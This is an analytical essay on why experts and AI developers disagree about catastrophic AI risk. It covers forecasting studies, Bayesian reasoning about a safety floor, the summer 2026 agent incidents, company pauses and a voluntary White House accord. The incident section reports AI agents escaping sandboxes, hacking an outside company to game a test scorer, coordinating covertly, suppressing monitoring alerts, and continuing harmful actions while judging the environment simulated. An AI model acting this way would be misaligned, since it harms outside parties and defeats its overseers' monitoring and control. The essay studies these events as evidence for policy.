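Other research supports the view that the dispute is mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued and find the basic points on which optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk contradict each other. About 40% of these points concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose risk estimates are near opposite ends of the range, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about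 whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a bad failure.

These results are mildly encouraging for joint evaluations, because evidence can in principle settle a dispute about causes or forecasts. But a test of today's models mainly establishes present facts, which account for only about a fifth of the disagreement. The small share for values may also be misleading, because a podcast guest can sound cautious without giving up the profit that a developer gives up by signing a safety floor.

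Ignorance may explain more of the disagreement outside a study like the institute's. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. Their answers fell into two clusters, with AI seen as a controllable tool in one and as an uncontrollable agent in the other. Those least worried about catastrophe also knew least about the ideas behind the worry. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

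The correlation doesn't show that teaching people these ideas would make them more worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship programme. The institute's sceptics are better evidence about the effect of learning these ideas, since they spent weeks studying the arguments and remained sceptical.

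### Aumann's theorem

A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 makes such lasting disagreement look puzzling. It concerns two people who start with the same *prior* (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) and revise it correctly when they receive private information. If their new estimates of an event are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal, even if neither person reveals any of their evidence.

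For example, suppose two developers both start with a 10% estimate that a type of model is dangerous, and each privately runs one test. Dangerous models fail the test 80% of the time and safe ones 20%. The first developer sees a failure and raises its estimate to 31%. The second sees a pass and lowers its estimate to 3%. When they announce these estimates, each can infer the other's result. The two results cancel out, and both developers return to 10%.

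The participants in the institute's study came reasonably close to common knowledge, since they posted their forecasts and discussed them for weeks, but they lacked a common prior. In Aumann's theorem, a common prior includes agreement about what any piece of evidence would mean, as when both developers in the example know how often a dangerous model fails the test. The participants had no such agreement. Ten said that a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. The sceptical and concerned groups each included some people who would be more worried and some who would be less. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become.

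The theorem also assumes that each person trusts the other to reason correctly. One sceptic said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and doubted that a change in their opinion should affect his or her own.

Developers are further from Aumann's conditions than these forecasters were. Most of their leaders haven't published a numerical estimate of the risk, and they have reasons to mislead. A company that fears regulation may understate the risk, and one that wants its competitors to slow down may exaggerate it, so developers have reason to discount each other's statements.

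### What has changed since 2023

Most of the cruxes remain open until 2030. The replication question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities, so an incident alone can't settle it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems. These incidents are more relevant to the crux about disabling a system that seeks power, because that question counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking. It is debatable whether pausing or containing a model counts as trying to disable it. But even if that crux clearly resolved yes, the participants' own forecasts imply that they would still disagree widely, with the median sceptic putting the risk at 0.2% and the median concerned participant at 30%.

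The institute has surveyed a larger group since 2025. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So the typical expert is quite unsure, and evidence should be able to change their forecasts.

The panel's views have changed only a little so far. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 74% of panellists stayed within one point of their earlier rating of AI's expected impact on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026. But the share of experts giving the most common answer, that AI would be the technology of the century, rose from 38% to 53%.

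Rapid technical progress hasn't shown which camp is right, because both expected roughly the same amount of it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), experts and superforecasters made similar near-term forecasts. Where they differed, experts expected somewhat more progress. The institute added that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

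The most recent figures on catastrophe come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the first of the summer's incidents at OpenAI. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave an unconditional 12%. The panels contain different people, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that experts have become more worried.

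Experts and superforecasters in the same survey agreed much more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A developer that expects such restrictions has one of DuPont's reasons to accept a shared limit, whatever it thinks about extinction.

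### How much evidence a floor would need

None of these studies examines how much evidence would persuade a sceptical developer to comply with a safety floor, so the calculation below does not come from them. It uses the 10% compliance threshold from the two-developer example, in which catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its *Bayes factor*, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The factor multiplies the odds that a person gives the claim:

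new odds = old odds × Bayes factor.

A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 5.4, from 0.0204 to 0.111, to reach the 10% threshold. A developer at 0.1%, like the median sceptic in 2023, would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 111.

| Believed risk at the start | Factor needed to reach 10% | After a factor of 5.4 | After a factor of one third |
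|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5.4 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 25% | already above 10% | 64% | 10% |

Alarming evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 5.4 raises the sceptical developer's estimate from 2% to the threshold and the worried developer's from 25% to 64%. The gap between their estimates grows from 23 points to 54, but the floor becomes easier to keep because neither developer gains by breaking it while the other complies. Reassuring evidence that divides the odds by three shrinks the gap to about 9 points but makes the floor harder to keep, because it lowers the worried developer's estimate to the threshold and leaves the sceptic's even further below it.

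Joint evaluations should therefore focus on whether the least worried developer at the frontier is above its own threshold, not on narrowing the belief gap. If the reassuring evidence is sound, losing the floor may not matter much, because the danger was smaller than the worried developer had feared. Losing it does harm when the evidence is misleading.

A factor of 5.4 is hard to reach but plausible. A joint evaluation would reach it if a certain alarming result appeared 80% of the time when catastrophe is coming and no more than about 15% of the time when it isn't. For a factor of 111, the second figure has to be below 1%. Several weaker results can also combine to reach these factors. Three independent results with a factor of 2 each would be enough for the 2% developer, and seven for the developer at 0.1%. But tests of similar models by similar methods are rarely independent, so in practice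 each developer would need more results.

The forecasters' answers suggest how much real events would change their estimates. A finding that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a factor of about 10. Two deadly AI disasters on their own would raise it by a factor of about 13. If the finding and the disasters were independent evidence, together they would take a sceptic just past 10%. But they aren't independent, since both would be signs that people were losing control of AI, and the organisers didn't ask about combinations. A developer who starts at 0.1% might therefore still be below the threshold after AI disasters had killed large numbers of people.

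A developer that puts the risk at 2% is a much easier case. If it reacted to the replication finding as strongly as the median sceptic did, its estimate would rise to about 17%.

News that AI is advancing rapidly might also be enough to persuade some developers. The median expert's risk estimates are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, a difference of about 5.4 times in odds. However, the head of a leading AI company probably expects rapid progress already, so a 2% estimate from that person would take it into account.

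All this assumes that both developers read the evidence in the same way, but participants in the 2023 study often didn't. The replication finding had a factor of about 10 for the median sceptic but only 1.1 for Blake, and it left the median concerned participant's estimate at 25%. Some concerned participants saw such a finding as good news, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. Developers who plan a joint evaluation would do well to state beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result, because otherwise a sceptic can accept the result and deny that it has any bearing on the risk.

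It would also be inconsistent for a sceptic to expect to be persuaded. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A developer who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% can therefore see at most a one-in-five chance that its estimate will ever reach 10%, and a developer at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-a-hundred chance. Both will probably regard joint tests as a formality, which may make them willing to take part but not to pay much for the tests.

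Concerned participants would probably be reassured slowly. If evaluators don't find the replication abilities by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 22.8%. Reaching 10% would take about nine independent pieces of news of that strength, so a worried developer is unlikely to abandon a safety floor just because a few years pass without bad news.

Lowering the threshold can greatly reduce the evidence needed to persuade a developer. One of the institute's sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If a developer that put the risk at 0.1% felt the same way when weighing risk against its own prize, and had a compliance threshold of 1%, the replication finding alone would be enough. Enforcement also reduces the evidence needed. In the two-developer example, a developer wants a binding floor once it believes the risk is above about 4.3%,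 and the developer at 2% needs a factor of only 2.2 to reach that level.

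## The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 as shared evidence

The forecasters in the 2023 study had to imagine alarming events, but by the summer of 2026 AI developers had real ones to examine. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction) broke into the systems of outside organisations, and the companies that built the agents published long accounts that every rival could read. This made the summer a rough natural test of whether shared evidence changes what developers do.

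### What the investigations found

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes, which are computers cut off from the outside world, without many of the safeguards on its public products. The agents found ways out of the sandboxes and onto the internet, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to May, when agents that should have been working separately began leaving messages for one another. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

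METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. According to OpenAI, the effort did not raise their scores, because the real scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to defeat.

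OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. The contractor Irregular had built the tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one case the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

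On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain that case. Other developers may have had similar trouble. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri, every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

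The evidence has serious gaps. OpenAI agreed to let Wijk and colleagues answer seven questions about how the agents behaved, but not to let them examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, the two questions a sceptic would most need answered. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The public has also seen only some of the cases. California's attorney general says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

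### Poor containment, score-seeking or misalignment

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what they mean for the risk of catastrophe.

The least alarming explanation is poor containment. Anthropic at first judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Security professionals viewed OpenAI's case similarly, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

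OpenAI's own findings partly support this explanation. Its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

If poor containment was the only problem, the incidents are weak evidence about catastrophe. A developer that puts the risk at 2% would expect some badly built tests whether or not AI will one day escape human control, so the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the developer's estimate hardly changes. A more worried developer could reply that carelessness is one way a catastrophe might happen. OpenAI has some of the best engineers in the industry, yet took about two months to understand what its agents were doing. Poor containment also explains only how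 the agents got out, not why they went on to attack another company.

OpenAI attributes that to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by means its developer never intended, and names attempts to cheat on the test as a primary driver of the attack. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

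Both sceptics and worried developers can accept this account. A system that pursues only a test score has no reason to hide its intentions for years, so people will probably catch it many times while its mistakes are still small. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents made elaborate attempts to deceive the scoring program but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A sceptic can therefore treat reward hacking as a fault that engineers will gradually remove. Worried developers can reply that a far more capable system might find that the surest way to a high score is to take control of the people who do the scoring.

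The most alarming explanation is that training has given the models harmful dispositions that better containment would only hide. Anthropic moved towards this view over the following weeks, and by 31 August it no longer thought the incidents were only operational failures. In its later assessment, it identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

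Mythos 5 had repeatedly written during its attack that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the attack with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that it was more likely to do real harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because of the model's reasoning, one of Anthropic's new automated monitors also treated the environment as simulated and would have missed the attack.

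The incidents changed Anthropic's view of how severe the consequences of such failures can be. But the company did not think it had found a new kind of misalignment, and it saw no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Reward hacking is a form of misalignment, so the dispute is largely about whether such behaviour will fade or grow as models improve. The companies' data support both possibilities. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. At OpenAI, severe cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

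The summer's events would need a Bayes factor of about 5.4 to raise a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk from 2% to the 10% compliance threshold. Someone who expects the behaviour to fade will find that figure much too high, while someone who expects it to grow may find it reasonable but was probably worried already.

### What the companies did

OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the known steps.

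| When | Developer | Step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments | Ended after about a month |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all cybersecurity evaluations | Resumed with new controls by 31 August |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Most training resumed after several weeks, though some environments were still off on 31 August |
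| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release | Ended after two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Held back its largest planned training run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October did not go ahead |

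*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's first pause. In early September, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading laboratory to reveal one. OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

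Google, Meta and xAI may have slowed some of their work without announcing it. Zuckerberg did say in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

Anthropic made the changes in the April entry because of evidence from inside the company, months before the public incidents provided shared evidence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security and related work alongside the summer pauses. According to Anthropic, the company-wide security effort behind that transfer began in early April, because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and the company's use of agents had grown so much. Anthropic also froze its training environments that month because it was creating them faster than it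 could check them for flaws that reward cheating.

The search that Anthropic began on 23 July is the best example of shared evidence changing a rival's conduct. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the day the search began, before it had identified any of the intrusions. The disclosure later led Anthropic to conclude that it also needed to strengthen the sandboxes themselves. Anthropic changed how it ran its tests without any joint body or agreement, though this was a much smaller concession than accepting a limit on the speed of development.

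### Whether beliefs or other pressures caused the pauses

The incidents led Anthropic and OpenAI to slow some of their work, but there is little sign that this was because anyone had come to think a catastrophe was more likely. Anthropic stopped its evaluations a week before it published its mildest interpretation of what had happened. OpenAI paused its training even though Altman was still calling the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" on 30 July, nine days after the company admitted responsibility for the attack.

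Self-protection is a simpler explanation. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A company has good reason to stop software that is breaking into its systems, whatever its leaders think about extinction. Because the company bears much of the damage itself, stopping is worthwhile even without an agreement with its rivals. A shared safety floor is meant instead for situations where a developer gains by continuing and everyone else bears most of the risk.

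The companies' reasons for resuming also fit this explanation. Anthropic told Axios that its pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and resumed training after fixing the flaws they found. Its largest training run is a partial exception, because OpenAI said it was holding that run back partly to gather more evidence that its models were aligned.

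OpenAI's first pause had another cause. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence that Astra, then its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI might have paused for that reason even if its agents had never attacked anyone.

AI developers' legal risk grew over the same months. Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. That day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without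 adequate safeguards. Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem.

Most of this legal scrutiny came too late to explain the first pauses. Anthropic stopped its evaluations in July, and OpenAI announced its first pause a month before California's subpoena. But Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and lawyers could have predicted legal trouble once a company's agents had broken into another company. A pause is useful evidence of good faith in court. Legal advice may therefore have contributed to the August pauses and, even more plausibly, to the September one.

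The fines are unlikely to have mattered much by themselves. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, since the complaint also covers statements to the public. The larger threats are an order to change how the company develops its models and the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices.

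Lawsuits could also lead companies to share less evidence. Platformer pointed out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish so much detail about the attack. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's later admission that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A rival's lawyers might conclude that their company should publish less about its own incidents. They might also conclude that it should publish more, because one of the complaints against OpenAI is that it disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents. This choice would matter less if the law required companies to report incidents, because a company that disclosed them would no longer be taking a risk that its silent rivals avoid.

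Pressure from employees is harder to weigh. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed an open letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. Employees often own company shares, so a slowdown could cost them money, which makes the letter better evidence of sincere worry than a company statement. But employees who were already worried were probably the most likely to sign, and the letter asked for coordination across the industry, not for a pause by one company.

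The companies' own risk reports are the best evidence that beliefs changed. Anthropic explicitly withdrew its first interpretation, which is embarrassing for a company, and signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to investigate further. OpenAI wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". Neither company said how likely it now thinks a catastrophe is. Both seem to have become more worried about what their current models might do. That worry is enough to justify a few weeks of repairs, but it may not make a developer willing to give up a lead.

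### Warning shots and the race

Tan argued that warning shots would not slow a race and might speed it up. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and both OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work. These pauses count against a broad version of Tan's claim, although his model covers only the final stage of a race, and the companies probably didn't think they had reached it.

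The pauses were short. OpenAI's two training pauses took up about 25 of the 72 days between its disclosure on 21 July and the restart on 1 October, and the first covered only part of its training. A company can make up a delay like that within one model generation. The two firms that paused were also the ones whose models had carried out the attacks, so the pauses don't show how a developer would respond to an accident if only its rivals were responsible.

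These firms' direct involvement may explain why they didn't behave as Tan predicts, since having an accident can weaken a developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals. Anthropic's reports show this happening slowly. On 30 July it listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. For example, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and the newest had stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic later reported that this stop may have been lucky, because the same model usually continued the attack when researchers reran parts of the incident. It still stressed that its models had acted alone and had never tried to conceal their actions, unlike OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's belief that it was safer than its rivals had probably weakened, but enough remained to give it a reason to stay ahead.

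Tan acknowledged that a severe enough warning shot could lead governments to impose liability. California sued OpenAI about four months after an attack that killed nobody, which suggests that governments may act sooner than he expected. But no court has ruled on the case, and OpenAI is the only company named in it. Liability for only one company slows it and may help its rivals. The FTC inquiry covers several laboratories, so any penalties from it would come closer to a shared safety floor.

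The repairs did not end the problem either. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet again in September, a month after the company had announced stronger safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research described several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

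Both companies stopped and restarted on their own terms, and neither is known to have made its pause depend on what a rival did. In its August post, Anthropic said it had already made company-level decisions to put safety before speed, but argued that pacing the whole industry requires coordination between government and industry that outsiders can verify.

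## The shelved standards body and the White House accord of September 2026

A shared safety floor needs someone to write it and check that developers meet it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed a body that could have done both for the whole American industry. The Trump administration considered the idea, then dropped it after the heads of three other companies reportedly warned President Trump against it. In late September, all six companies signed a much weaker accord.

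### A referee modelled on Wall Street's

The model for the new body was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it. Expulsion is a serious penalty because the law bars most firms from selling securities to the public unless they are members.

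Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in July. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, describes it as a US-led body that would examine the most advanced models before release. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* gives the details. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of the money. Any model that reached certain benchmarks would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became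 serious enough.

A sceptical developer could accept a 30-day review that it expected to find nothing. But Hassabis's plan openly led from voluntary tests to compulsory ones, and possibly to a limit on the pace of development, so a sceptic had good reason to judge the voluntary tests by the restrictions that could follow.

The same worry had come up in May, when Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order at the last minute. The order would have given the government up to 90 days' access to the most powerful models before release. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning to object. The draft explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement, but Sacks was concerned that the voluntary review could one day become mandatory. Technology companies had also pushed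 to shorten the 90 days to 14. The order Trump signed in June encourages developers to give 30 days' access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

It isn't clear how far the talks about a standards body got. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the original report, says that the three companies were holding discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September. The Italian site TecnoAndroid says they had reached an understanding on a FINRA-style body over the summer. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* says that government officials had also circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models.

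Trump decided against the body on the advice of Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. *Bez zmian. Ta trójka miała przekonać Trumpa*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that draws on Forbes, adds that the three men spoke to him separately. They feared that a new regulator would cement the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

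These are second-hand accounts of private conversations. In May, the Washington Post had also named Musk and Zuckerberg among those who talked Trump out of the earlier order. Musk called that report false, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only after Trump cancelled the order. Trump may also have needed little persuading to shelve the standards body, since he has called warnings about unregulated AI a "HOAX". But his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been meeting almost daily with officials who wanted more safeguards, so the decision could probably have been different.

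### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* sets out his three-step plan.

The first is for frontier developers to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.

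The second step is coordination between the leading companies, with help from the US government and other democracies. Amodei hoped the companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments, and Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still, and a full slowdown or pause would be hardest. Amodei argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives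 up little strategic advantage and could make the world much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. He also endorsed pacing, by which he meant rapid progress that is still "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and careful safety arguments have significant costs. He welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also said that the three companies could work together on safety without an exemption, according to the Indian magazine Business Today. Altman reportedly told employees that the industry would have to set up a body without relying on the US government to lead.

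Business Today counts Hassabis among the essay's supporters. His own proposal already provided for a coordinated slowdown, so supporting the essay required him to accept little that was new.

Musk wrote "Dario is right". But TVN24 notes that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, his AI company xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) announced no plan to slow down or work with other laboratories. Praising a rival's essay is even weaker evidence of what a developer believes than signing a voluntary safety floor, which is already weak evidence.

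### Zuckerberg's and Huang's case against coordination

Zuckerberg replied in a post on 15 September, arguing that markets already reward safety because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and don't do what they ask. The law adds to this incentive, since a company whose AI causes harm faces "significant liability", as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. On this view, every laboratory has a reason to develop its models at a safe pace and can do so without the others.

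As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its AI agent Muse for several months to make it safe and secure, and said "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". He added that one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to commit most computing power to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement.

Huang made a similar case the same day at a Salesforce conference. He said that a company that notices a safety problem should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Huang also called the choice between speed and safety a false one and saw no need for new laws. TecnoAndroid adds that he considers safety fears exaggerated and thinks regulation would let China overtake the United States.

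Amodei said at the same conference that companies use perhaps 5% or 10% of the value existing AI could provide, so AI developers would still have plenty to sell even under a complete freeze. If he is right, developers have less to gain from racing ahead than it seems, though one that falls behind a rival could still lose its customers.

Zuckerberg's argument is strong for faults that customers notice. If an agent ignores its user's instructions, people will stop paying for it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and no customer was relying on them. Liability covers harm to outsiders, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, so its worst financial outcome is bankruptcy whether it causes a trillion dollars of damage or kills everyone. Markets and courts should therefore deter small and medium-sized failures reasonably well, but give a company little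 extra reason to avoid the largest ones.

The delay to Muse fits this pattern. Meta accepted a real loss on its own, but an unsafe agent would have hurt its customers and reputation. The delay may therefore well have benefited Meta overall, unlike the restraint that a safety floor is meant to produce.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders at the White House, where he and the heads of six companies signed a joint commitment. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* names the company signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

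The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

The newsletter AI Central notes that the accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout. The accord contains no deadlines, named auditors, enforcement mechanism or consequences for a company that ignores it. It ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", and Trump called it "morally binding", but no one is responsible for holding the companies to it.

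| What Amodei asked for | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access | An independent auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Common safety standards for the leading companies | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| An antitrust waiver for coordination on safety | Nothing |
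| Government regulation | A remark that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time |
| Agreements with other countries, up to a possible pause | Nothing |

The accord therefore keeps measures that a company can carry out by itself and leaves out everything that limits speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. One company's audit could be far more demanding than another's, and a rival comparing the two might learn little about which company was more careful.

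AI Central claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. That is probably close to true for OpenAI and Anthropic, but an outside audit of safeguards that reports to a board committee may be new for some of the others. AI Central also claims that the accord's terms are weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. This is wrong about Meta and Nvidia, which had asked for no common rules.

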